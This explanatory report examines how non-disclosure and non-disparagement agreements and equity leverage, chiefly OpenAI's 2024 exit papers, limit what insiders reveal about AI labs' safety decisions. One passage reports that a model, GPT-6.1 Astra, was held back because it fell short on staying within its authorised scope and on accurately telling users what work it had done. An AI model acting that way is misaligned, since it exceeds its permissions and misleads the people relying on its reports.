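# How non-disparagement agreements and NDAs shape the public evidence about AI labs

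## Where outside knowledge of AI labs comes from and what the contracts restrict

AI labs are the few companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They decide in private whether to test, delay or release a model. Current and former employees are best placed to describe those decisions, but many have signed contracts that limit what they may say. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract, or a confidentiality clause in one, that forbids revealing specified information, whether flattering or not. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company, even with facts or opinions that are not secret. Such terms became a public issue in AI in May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI made departing staff choose between signing a non-disparagement clause and losing equity they had already earned,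 as Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* recounted.

Without insiders' accounts, the public depends on what the companies choose or have to publish. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that most of the shared information about developers' practices comes from the developers' own deliberate disclosures. Those disclosures are incomplete in places. The report drew on a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers for openness. They averaged 47% for what they published about their models' risks and 31% for what they published about reducing those risks.

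The question of who inside a lab can delay a model's launch, and whether anyone has done so, illustrates how the public record accumulates.

In September 2024, OpenAI announced that it had given its Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, the authority to hold back a release over safety concerns (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee is a group of board members led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. In a November 2025 interview with the Associated Press, Kolter confirmed that the committee could request delays (O'Brien, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, 2025). He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

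Kolter gave an answer at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought over its conversion into a more conventional business. He testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed models many other times, and that he had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the conversion, welcomed the testimony but pointed out that the public still lacks details about when and why the committee stepped in. Outsiders also can't tell whether the committee had already delayed a model when Kolter declined to answer O'Brien. Keeping a board committee's confidence is different from being bound by an employee's exit contract, but it can also leave the public without an answer, as it did for readers of the interview.

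Some delays become public because the company announces them. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of a model called Astra to add safety measures (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). In September it held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about the work it had done (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Neither Beaumont nor Rai mentions Kolter's committee. The public learned that researchers had objected and learned the company's stated reasons, but not who made the final decision.

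### What an outsider can draw on

Company documents make up most of the record. Labs publish safety frameworks, posts about governance, and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the risks its makers found. These documents cover the labs' rules in more detail than the occasions when someone used them. In a 2024 post, OpenAI wrote that its safety committee had reviewed the safety results for its o1 model, but did not say whether the members had asked for any changes.

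Former staff also give their own accounts, often in a post when they leave. Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team working on how to keep future AI systems under control, wrote in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI scraps controversial nondisparagement agreement with employees*). This is a serious charge from someone in a position to know, but it doesn't mention a specific model or meeting, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone at OpenAI ever stopped a launch.

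An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, though the person can decline to answer, as Kolter did. Anonymous sources sometimes disclose more. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* relayed interviews that The Washington Post held in 2026 with two Google DeepMind employees, who withheld their names because they feared action from the company. Readers cannot check how close such sources were to events or what they stand to gain, so they must rely on the newspaper's judgement. Leaked documents remove some of this dependence because they show the exact wording of a policy or contract. Vox's reporting on OpenAI relied on exit papers that its journalist had read herself. But someone chooses which documents to leak, and outsiders do not know what the others contain.

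Compelled testimony, meaning statements or documents that people produce under subpoena, oath or court order, is the best check on everything above because private contracts generally cannot block it. But lawyers ask about what their case requires. Musk's suit concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit, which may be why the number of Kolter's requests, two, became public but their dates did not.

Voluntary accounts from insiders matter most when a lab departs from its own rules. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that a company may break no law by releasing a model without following its published safety protocol. A regulator may then have no grounds to ask questions. California has since narrowed this gap. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI faces penalties under a state law, SB 53, if it fails to comply with one of its two safety frameworks. Enforcement still depends on someone noticing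 the failure, usually an employee.

Thirteen current and former workers with ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made this argument in an open letter in June 2024. They wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, "current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable" (quoted in Engadget). They also said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. The signatories were arguing for their own freedom to speak, and an insider's view has limits. An engineer may see only part of a decision, and may hold a grudge or a large stake in the company. These are reasons to compare the accounts of many insiders, but outsiders can't do that when only a few insiders talk.

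### What each clause blocks

Imagine an engineer who leaves a lab after watching one launch slip. She would like to say three things, all invented here.

A confidentiality clause prohibits a statement such as "In March the safety committee held the model back for three weeks because the biology tests were unfinished." The statement makes the company look careful, but the clause restricts sharing the information whether it is flattering or critical.

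The second statement is "I think the managers there treat safety testing as a formality." A confidentiality clause alone probably wouldn't prohibit this, because it reveals no secret. A non-disparagement clause prohibits it, but would let her praise the managers freely.

The third statement is, "I can't discuss my old employer, because I signed an agreement when I left." It contains nothing about models or managers, so only a ban on revealing the agreement itself blocks it. It is probably the most important of the three for interpreting silence, because it tells outsiders to discount the silence of former staff who have signed. Without it, outsiders can't distinguish a person under contract from a person with nothing to report. OpenAI's exit agreement banned signers from revealing that it existed, according to the Vox reporting that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward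 Former Employees* excerpted.

An NDA by itself leaves room for general criticism of the kind Leike posted. If signers are also bound by a non-disparagement clause, they can offer only general praise, from which readers learn almost nothing.

Under mutual non-disparagement, the company also promises not to criticise the former employee, which benefits them and can make the agreement harder to give up. A general release is a document signed on leaving that gives up legal claims against the employer. It often includes other promises, so someone who signs it as routine paperwork may also be agreeing to stay quiet. In many places, the law overrides these restrictions for a protected disclosure, which is a report legally shielded from retaliation and contractual gags.

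The timing of the signature matters. People sign employment contracts before they know anything worth telling, and they forget the clauses. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* described how some staff at Google DeepMind in Britain discovered a lifelong non-disparagement clause in their own contracts only after a former colleague, Sofia Liguori, talked about hers to the BBC in October 2026. An employee who is asked to sign on her last day already knows what she would want to say, so the company has to offer her something, or threaten to withhold something, to get her signature. Those who sign go quiet, and those who refuse usually lose whatever the company offered or threatened to withhold.

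### Why equity gives the company leverage

The labs pay employees mostly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units in the company. At OpenAI, stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across some 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures that Fore cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). Fore put the starting salary for many roles at a little over $200,000, so the average stock award was around seven times that, though the average includes some enormous packages and many smaller ones.

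Employees earn this equity in stages, a process called vesting, and vested equity is the part they already own. Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the usual start-up schedule as four years with a one-year cliff, which is the minimum time an employee must stay before any equity vests. On a $4 million grant, the first $1 million would vest after twelve months, so someone who left after eleven would get nothing. Tech companies use the cliff to avoid giving stock to people who leave quickly or do not work out, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

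In April 2025, OpenAI cut the time new employees must work before their first equity vests from twelve months to six, and in December it told staff it was abolishing the requirement, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca writes in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (2025) that the company wanted new hires to take risks without fearing they would lose their jobs before receiving any equity. As a result, even someone who leaves after a few months may now have vested equity to protect.

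Before its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI paid staff in profit participation units (PPUs). Sherwood News explained that OpenAI's investors held a right to part of a subsidiary's profits rather than conventional shares, so employees received a similar right instead of the stock units and options that other technology companies grant.

PPUs and private shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so holders mostly wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can turn their equity into cash. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* (Victor and Woo) describes an early one, in which investors bought employees' profit units. In December 2024, about 400 current and former OpenAI employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, up to a total of $1.6 billion, or an average of up to $4 million per person (Fortune, 2024). A sale in October 2025 was larger.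 *OpenAI Tender Offer Explained* (Negi), a vendor's page that relays Reuters, reports that more than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion in total, and that roughly 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million per person.

These sales have rules about who may take part. In the SoftBank sale, for example, only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell. A former employee can therefore own vested equity and still depend on the company's goodwill to sell it. This means a lab can withhold the equity itself, a place in the next sale, or both from someone who will not sign.

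### Why companies want these terms

There are good but limited reasons for confidentiality. A lab's training methods are very valuable to its rivals, and an engineer who changes jobs knows many of them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that AI companies are reluctant to share information even with governments because they fear leaks could expose their intellectual property and trade secrets and damage their reputations. A former employee who publishes a model's weak points, or the steps by which it helped with a biological weapon, may alert the people best able to misuse that information. Colleagues also have a claim to privacy, since staff who expect to read their remarks in a newspaper will argue less freely about whether to delay a launch. And a mutual promise to stay quiet lets a company and a former employee settle a dispute.

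OpenAI relied on reasons of this kind in October 2026, after it dismissed three people who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. In a statement quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The three disputed this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that OpenAI had accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he had never shared company secrets. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. To prove its case, OpenAI might have to describe the information its policy is meant to protect.

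Most of these reasons support NDAs but give much weaker support to non-disparagement clauses, because an opinion about management reveals no training method and helps nobody build a weapon. Only two of the reasons, protecting reputation and ending a dispute, call for a ban on criticism itself. Bommasani and colleagues doubted that even the stronger reasons require as much secrecy as the labs now keep. They argued that companies in such a young industry could publish more with minimal harm to security, privacy or trade secrets.

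Financial incentives can also keep people quiet. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may censor themselves when they all gain from a rise in the company's value, and that those under confidentiality agreements may fear that talking even to a reviewer would be a breach. A contented former employee with shares to sell might have stayed silent even without an agreement.

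Someone who leaves on friendly terms with millions in unsold equity loses little by signing a non-disparagement agreement, and afterwards has good reason to be careful. People angry or frightened enough to give up the money can talk about whatever the NDA does not cover. If leavers divide in this way, the public record contains a selection effect. It would over-represent people who left on bad terms or at financial cost, and miss both those who were satisfied and those who were worried but could not afford to refuse. Ordinary reticence could produce part of the same pattern, so the claim that the contracts themselves distort which departures the public hears about needs testing.

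## OpenAI's exit agreement and the threat to vested equity

Outsiders can read OpenAI's exit agreement because former employees leaked it. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, resigned along with Jan Leike. Leike's first announcement was just "I resigned", and other former staff would not explain why people were leaving. On 17 May Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, offered an explanation for the silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). She reported seeing an agreement that barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. Five days later Vox published her second report, along with key documents from the hundreds of pages that sources had given her.

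### From the equity grant to the exit papers

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a message leaked to Vox that the provision threatening employees' equity had been in place since 2019. The documents Vox published date from 2023 and 2024, so the 2019 date depends on Kwon's word, but he had little reason to make the problem look older than it was.

Employees held their units through two holding companies named Aestas. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (10 April 2023) gave departing employees 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't sign, the company would reduce their units to zero, backdated to the day they left, and they would have to return any payout received on those units since then. Unvested units lapsed on departure anyway, so the 60-day rule only affected units the person had already earned.

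The Aestas rule described the release only as a waiver of legal claims, but required it to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which left the drafting to OpenAI. An employee who read the rule carefully would have had no reason to expect the release to include a promise never to criticise the company.

She found out when she resigned. The exit letter from OpenAI (2024), signed by Kwon and by Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, repeated the 60-day condition in a single sentence. The General Release that followed had 25 numbered clauses, and a few of them did most of the work:

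- **Payment (clause 1).** The employee would keep her vested units. OpenAI offered no severance or other new money, so it was paying her with something she had already earned.
- **Criticism (clause 14).** She promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. The promise also protected its officers, directors and investors. It had no end date and no exception for statements that were true.
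- **Secrecy (clause 10).** She would "now and forever" keep the terms confidential from everyone but her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family. If one of them talked, she was liable.
- **Company information (clause 12).** She would keep proprietary information secret, which OpenAI defined to include its policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies".
- **Breach (clause 11).** If OpenAI proved that she had broken these promises, it could take back the units and recover its legal costs.
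- **Deadline (clause 24).** The document was void unless she signed within seven days.

The secrecy clause in this copy covers the agreement's terms, which is slightly narrower than the ban Piper reported on acknowledging that the agreement existed. The wording may have varied, since Vox published three versions of the exit papers. Under this copy, a former employee could perhaps have said she had signed an agreement, but not that it stopped her from criticising OpenAI.

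The release still allowed a signer to give information to state and federal agencies, obey a court order (after notifying OpenAI's HR department) and exercise labour rights that no contract can waive. If she complained to a regulator, its terms barred her from taking the same complaint to a journalist.

An employee had 60 days to deliver a release, but the one OpenAI drafted expired after seven, and she had no right to another. Clause 9 of the release had her affirm that she was signing without duress. Vox found the seven-day limit in two cases it reviewed. When one employee asked for an extra week to examine the papers, a company representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing could affect the equity and added, "We're just doing things by the book." Piper consulted four experts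 in employment and labour law, and one of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

### Blocking the sale instead

One former employee declined to sign the first version and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its approach. In later papers that he showed Vox, the company warned that he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed.

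The Aestas agreement also provided a basis for this second threat. It let the holding company's manager, another OpenAI entity, decide when a tender offer took place, at what price, and who could take part. Because nobody could transfer units without the company's consent, exclusion from tender offers could make a holder's units worthless in practice while OpenAI stayed private. Exclusion also let the company maintain, accurately, that it had not taken anyone's equity.

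Vox also reported that OpenAI could, at its sole discretion, wipe out the vested equity of any employee it terminated. The Aestas, LLC agreement was narrower. It let the company cancel a former employee's units on certain grounds, which did not include the end of employment. One ground was a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, which a company might claim about a prominent critic. OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for the units' fair market value, and she would then miss any later rise in their price. Employees held their units directly in another Aestas company, governed by a parallel agreement whose wording may have been closer to Vox's description.

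### The payoffs for someone leaving

Suppose an engineer leaves with $2 million in vested units and $350,000 in other savings. The table shows what could happen to her in spring 2024, before OpenAI withdrew the threat.

| What she does | What OpenAI does | Her units | Her freedom to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and keeps quiet | Nothing | Keeps $2 million, and can sell if admitted to a tender offer | None in public |
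| Signs, then criticises | Brings a claim for breach | May lose $2 million and owe legal costs | Used, at the price of a dispute |
| Refuses | Cancels the units | Loses $2 million | Free, within the NDA she signed on joining |
| Refuses | Bars her from tender offers | Holds $2 million that she cannot sell | Free, within the same NDA |
| Refuses | Nothing | Keeps $2 million | Free, within the same NDA |

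If she refuses to sign, she loses money only if OpenAI cancels her equity, and she has a week to guess whether it will. If she puts the chance at only 10%, her expected loss from refusing is $200,000. Most people would give up more than that to avoid the risk, because losing 85% of everything they own would hurt far more than a series of small losses adding up to the same amount. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Under that assumption, she would accept a certain loss of a little over $400,000 to avoid the 10% risk.

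A departing employee who refuses to sign the agreement keeps the right to criticise OpenAI but risks losing her vested equity. Even if she has a complaint to make, most of the benefit goes to other people, who learn something about the company, while she bears the whole cost. According to Vox, most former employees gave in to the pressure to sign.

Departing employees with no vested equity had none to lose by refusing to sign the exit agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* collects former employees' statements about whether they signed. One person said they had left before their vesting cliff and had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. Another confirmed signing what they called "the secret general release".

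### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI since 2022, left in 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He posted that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans.

On LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI safety post, a user called simeon_c suggested that charitable funders compensate Kokotajlo, both to reward his refusal and to encourage others to do the same. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. He later clarified that this counted the equity as part of the net worth, so giving it up left the family with about 15%. A later profile valued the equity at about $2 million.

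He wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI in future, but he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention". He was giving up most of his family's wealth for an option he might never use. Few people would do that even if they shared his worries, so his example is weak evidence of how many of his colleagues had similar concerns.

The secrecy had worked well enough that even people on a forum with close ties to the field did not know what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In the same discussion, one participant assumed that Kokotajlo must have meant unvested equity, since companies don't usually tie vested equity to an exit agreement. After the details came out, the participant added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

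Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement, but he pointed out that he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had signed when he joined. In June 2024 he helped organise the open letter from AI workers and told a reporter that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that he made only one specific complaint in the reporter's article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that the agreements employees sign when they join might explain why the charges seemed thin.

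In August he gave a more specific account. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his estimate that nearly half the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. Such a claim is more useful to outsiders than a general charge of recklessness, because journalists can compare it with public announcements and staff profiles. Making it would have been risky for anyone who had signed the General Release, because the release listed staffing as proprietary information.

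Kokotajlo has confirmed that he kept his equity. Altman's first public offer of help, on 18 May, was to former employees who had signed the exit agreement, and a LessWrong participant noticed that it left out someone who had refused. According to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI told former staff in a memo a few days later that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed.

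This outcome does not show that the threat was empty. Kokotajlo had announced his resignation by 18 April. If he left that month, his 60 days had not run out when OpenAI backed down on 23 May, so the company had not yet had to decide whether to cancel his units. When he refused to sign, he believed he was giving up the money.

### What Altman and Kwon knew

The day after Piper's first report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier and took the blame for it not being caught sooner.

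The documents fit poorly with both accounts. Altman had signed the Aestas agreement 13 months before his apology, once for the manager and twice on behalf of the members, and his is the only name on its signature page. Kwon had signed the exit letter, which stated in plain language that departing employees must sign a release to keep their vested units. Vox also reported that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the General Release.

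Altman therefore approved a rule that cancelled vested units, but his signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered it. The rule is on page 51 of the agreement, and chief executives sign many documents that their lawyers prepare. It also doesn't mention criticism, so Altman could have known that leavers had to sign a release without knowing that the release would stop them from criticising OpenAI. That would not fully justify his statement, because he was apologising for the threat to equity, which was in the rule he signed. He may have signed the rule without reading it, forgotten it, or meant only that he hadn't known how his staff were using it. We can't tell from the papers which of these explanations is right, or whether he was telling the truth.

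Kwon is harder to excuse because he signed the exit letter as general counsel, and the letter is short and states the condition in one sentence. The published copy shows the year but not the day, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI sent it before or after the team noticed the problem. Either Kwon signed a threat whose significance he says nobody had noticed, or OpenAI was still making the threat after it had recognised the mistake. He may have let staff add his signature to a routine form, which would explain the oversight, but he would still be responsible for the form.

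Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the Aestas papers without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologized for the distress caused but did not answer directly. The company also did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted the documents he had signed.

Press accounts drew different conclusions from this evidence. Business Insider fairly wrote that the Vox report called Altman's claim into question. Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know, a stronger conclusion than a signature can support. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about what he had known.

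Somebody at OpenAI understood how the provision worked and was using it to obtain signatures, even if neither Altman nor Kwon was aware of it. In spring 2024, company representatives were warning departing employees about their equity by email, and when one of them resisted, OpenAI threatened to exclude that person from tender offers. Vox could not establish who had authorised that threat.

### Why the threat worked without being used

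OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

OpenAI's claim that it had not taken anyone's vested equity may well be true. Kokotajlo is the only person either Vox report names as having given up equity, and he ended up keeping his. OpenAI's fuller statement said that it had not taken vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people had refused to sign and kept their units. But under the Aestas agreement, the company was supposed to cancel the units of anyone who missed the 60-day deadline. If OpenAI had been letting people who refused keep their units without saying so, its representatives were warning departing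 employees of a penalty that it did not apply.

Departing employees had no way of knowing that OpenAI had not cancelled anyone's vested equity. The company had published no record of what happened to people who refused to sign, and those who had signed could not discuss the terms with a colleague who was about to leave. Someone with a week to decide had only the written rule and the company's emails to go on, and according to both, the equity was at risk. When people signed for that reason, OpenAI did not have to decide whether to carry out the threat. We would therefore expect no cancellations if the threat was working well, so outsiders can infer little from their absence about how much pressure people felt.

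Cancelling a former employee's vested units might have weakened OpenAI's position. That person would have lost most of their reason to stay quiet and gained a reason to sue, and a lawsuit could have exposed the agreement to everyone else.

The pressure also lasted long after the final week, because a signer who kept her units could still lose them for a critical remark years later and needed OpenAI's permission each time she wanted to sell. Equity that someone cannot sell can worry them even without an explicit threat. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. He did not say that it affected what he was willing to say about OpenAI.

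OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity did not settle whether former employees would be allowed to sell it. When Vox asked whether the company had excluded former employees from tender offers or planned to, a spokesperson said that they had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That covered people who had joined a competitor, but the spokesperson did not mention those who had refused to sign or had criticised the company. Piper noted that OpenAI had not yet promised not to exclude them.

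## What OpenAI released former staff from in 2024 and what stayed in force

On 23 May 2024, the day after Vox published the exit papers, OpenAI sent former employees a memo undoing part of what they had signed, and shared it with current staff. Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) reports that Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the full text on X with the comment "I guess that settles that". For most people the memo probably settled whether OpenAI would take their vested units, but it was less clear about what they could now say.

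### The promises in the memo

OpenAI first told each recipient that they "may have been informed" that they had to sign a general release, including a non-disparagement provision, to keep their vested units. This understated the matter, since the company's own exit letter included that condition. OpenAI then promised that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not the person had signed. This removed the penalty for refusing to sign or for criticising OpenAI later.

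OpenAI also gave up its rights under the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses. A non-solicitation clause typically stops a former employee from recruiting former colleagues or taking customers. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would not enforce either kind of clause in any other contract the person might have signed. OpenAI said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork" for people leaving in future, which left it free to negotiate such clauses individually.

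OpenAI did not send all former employees the same wording. Some compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post meant to find out who was still bound. In one version, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That appears to cover the whole document, including the clause that kept its terms secret, but OpenAI could change its intention. In another version, OpenAI said it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". This is a firmer commitment, but it does not cover the secrecy clause.

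Beth Barnes, the head of research at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had signed the general release and received one of the narrower emails. She doubted its legal status because the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties. A court might still hold OpenAI to a written promise that people had relied on. Barnes also thought that suing someone over reasonable criticism about safety would be totally against the company's interests. Jacob Hilton, another former employee whom OpenAI released, made a similar point and concluded that the contract's main effect had always depended on how constrained each signer felt. If so, how much an informal email freed a signer could depend on how much that person trusted OpenAI.

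### The exception for mutual agreements

OpenAI did not release anyone whose non-disparagement provision was mutual, meaning it also bound the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering "a majority" of past employees. An engineer with a week to sign a standard form is unlikely to get a mutual provision, but a co-founder or an executive with a lawyer can ask for one, and the company has more reason to agree. The exception therefore applies mostly to senior people, who are the most likely to have been present for the company's largest decisions.

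OpenAI did not name them. Piper wrote in the same LessWrong discussion that the group included Ilya Sutskever and probably the former OpenAI staff who lead Anthropic. Hilton's "strong guess" was that it consisted of the people who first left for Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior staff.

The exception has a reasonable defence. If OpenAI had released these people while still bound by its own promise, they could have disparaged the company when it could not disparage them. But OpenAI could have offered to cancel both promises with the other person's consent, and its statement included no such offer.

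The handful of former staff whose contracts still bar them from criticising OpenAI may be a large share of the people who can describe how its leaders behaved. If Piper is right, some of them now run Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. These former staff may also be unable to disclose the restriction, if their agreements contain the same secrecy clause as the published release.

### Who confirmed their release

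The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed exit agreements. It found only five who had publicly reported being released, and took this as a sign that OpenAI had not sent the emails to everyone. Its main concern was former employees who now evaluated AI models or worked on AI policy, some of them in government, because a person who cannot criticise a lab is badly placed to judge it.

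Some people on the list of concern had never signed a non-disparagement agreement. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, was one of several who got their names removed by saying so. Others may have been free of the agreement but unsure whether they could mention it. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a non-profit and gave no equity, was released from the non-disparagement clause and wanted to announce it, but then noticed they were still bound not to reveal that the clause had existed. They wrote to OpenAI's HR department and got permission before saying anything.

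Piper was confident that OpenAI had released former employees widely. About half a dozen had spoken to her before the memo, and all of them later told her that they had been released. She saw no way the company could have singled them out while leaving most others bound. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not reliably receive it, but OpenAI reliably released them when they asked.

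Her evidence is better than the count of five, because so few people announce their release that silence is almost no evidence that someone is still bound. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular former employee is still bound, and that 1% of released people say so publicly. If that person says nothing, the chance rises only to 10.1%. The post's reply was that people in policy and evaluation jobs had much more reason to clarify their position. If half of them would do so once released, the same silence raises the chance to 18%, which is notable but far from proof. Hilton said that some people stayed quiet because they were still deciding what to say or feared other forms of retaliation, and that most did not want to criticise a former employer or attach their names to a controversy.

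OpenAI probably released most signers. Piper's contacts can't rule out exceptions among a few prominent people, and those exceptions would matter most to the public record.

### Confidentiality and unvested equity

A released employee could again say, for example, that managers treated safety testing as a formality, but she still could not reveal that a committee had held back a model in March, because OpenAI had not released her from the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining. Barnes considered such agreements one of the biggest obstacles to criticism of labs. She thought the non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public information, since the NDA already covered anything people had seen inside. That goes a little too far, because general criticism like Leike's can draw on inside experience without disclosing secrets.

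Barnes also listed informal pressures, which OpenAI could not have removed by memo. A lab can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.

OpenAI's promise about equity covered only vested units. That limit matters mainly to current employees, who could lose all their unvested units if they speak out and the company dismisses them.

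### Access to share sales after 2024

OpenAI had held three tender offers by spring 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reported that former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two of the sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Former employees who worked for competitors had to sell through separate private deals. OpenAI explained that it was legally required to share certain information with everyone in the same tender, and that this could include unannounced details of its business with Microsoft. That is a fair reason for handling sales by competitors' staff separately, but not for setting a lower limit for everyone who had left.

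In late May, a former employee asked OpenAI whether it would exclude anyone from future equity sales, and in what circumstances. He had no answer by 11 June, when CNBC published its story. A spokesperson told CNBC that OpenAI had previously let every "eligible" holder, including people who had left, sell at one price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". The reference to what people signed went beyond the company's May statement to Vox. It suggests that OpenAI had not carried out its threat to bar people who refused to sign, although "eligible" leaves some doubt.

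Some people also worried about OpenAI's right to buy out former employees at fair market value. When employees received units, they had to send the US tax authority a document that put the grant's fair market value at $0, so some asked whether the company could take their units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0.

CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that later in June the company set the same sales limit for current and former staff and allowed people working for competitors to join the official sales. OpenAI also promised not to enforce the forced buy-out and to revise its documents accordingly. Current employees would still go first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. CNBC reported no change to an older condition in the exit papers, which required sellers to comply with "all applicable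 company policies, as determined by OpenAI". A condition that broad could give the company grounds to exclude a critic from the sales.

The preference for current staff mattered in the next sale. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that holders had $2 billion of eligible stock in December 2024, while SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion. OpenAI guaranteed that eligible current employees could sell the full $10 million each and former employees at least $2 million. If many holders sold, a former employee might be able to sell no more than under the old limit. But the amount now depended on how many others sold, not on what she had signed or said. Even the former OpenAI employees who had founded Anthropic seemed to qualify.

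Former staff were still among the planned sellers in the 2025 sale, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees without outside investors, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. In that sale, OpenAI both chose the sellers and paid them.

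OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 replaced PPUs with shares, but shares in a private company are no easier to sell without its cooperation. The change also makes OpenAI's 2024 promises harder to interpret. They referred to "Vested Units" and to documents that governed units, so outsiders can't tell from those papers whether OpenAI has similar rights to cancel or buy back the new shares. A stock-market listing would help former employees more, because they could sell to anyone, usually after a waiting period. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, though Mint noted reports that it might wait until 2027.

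### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

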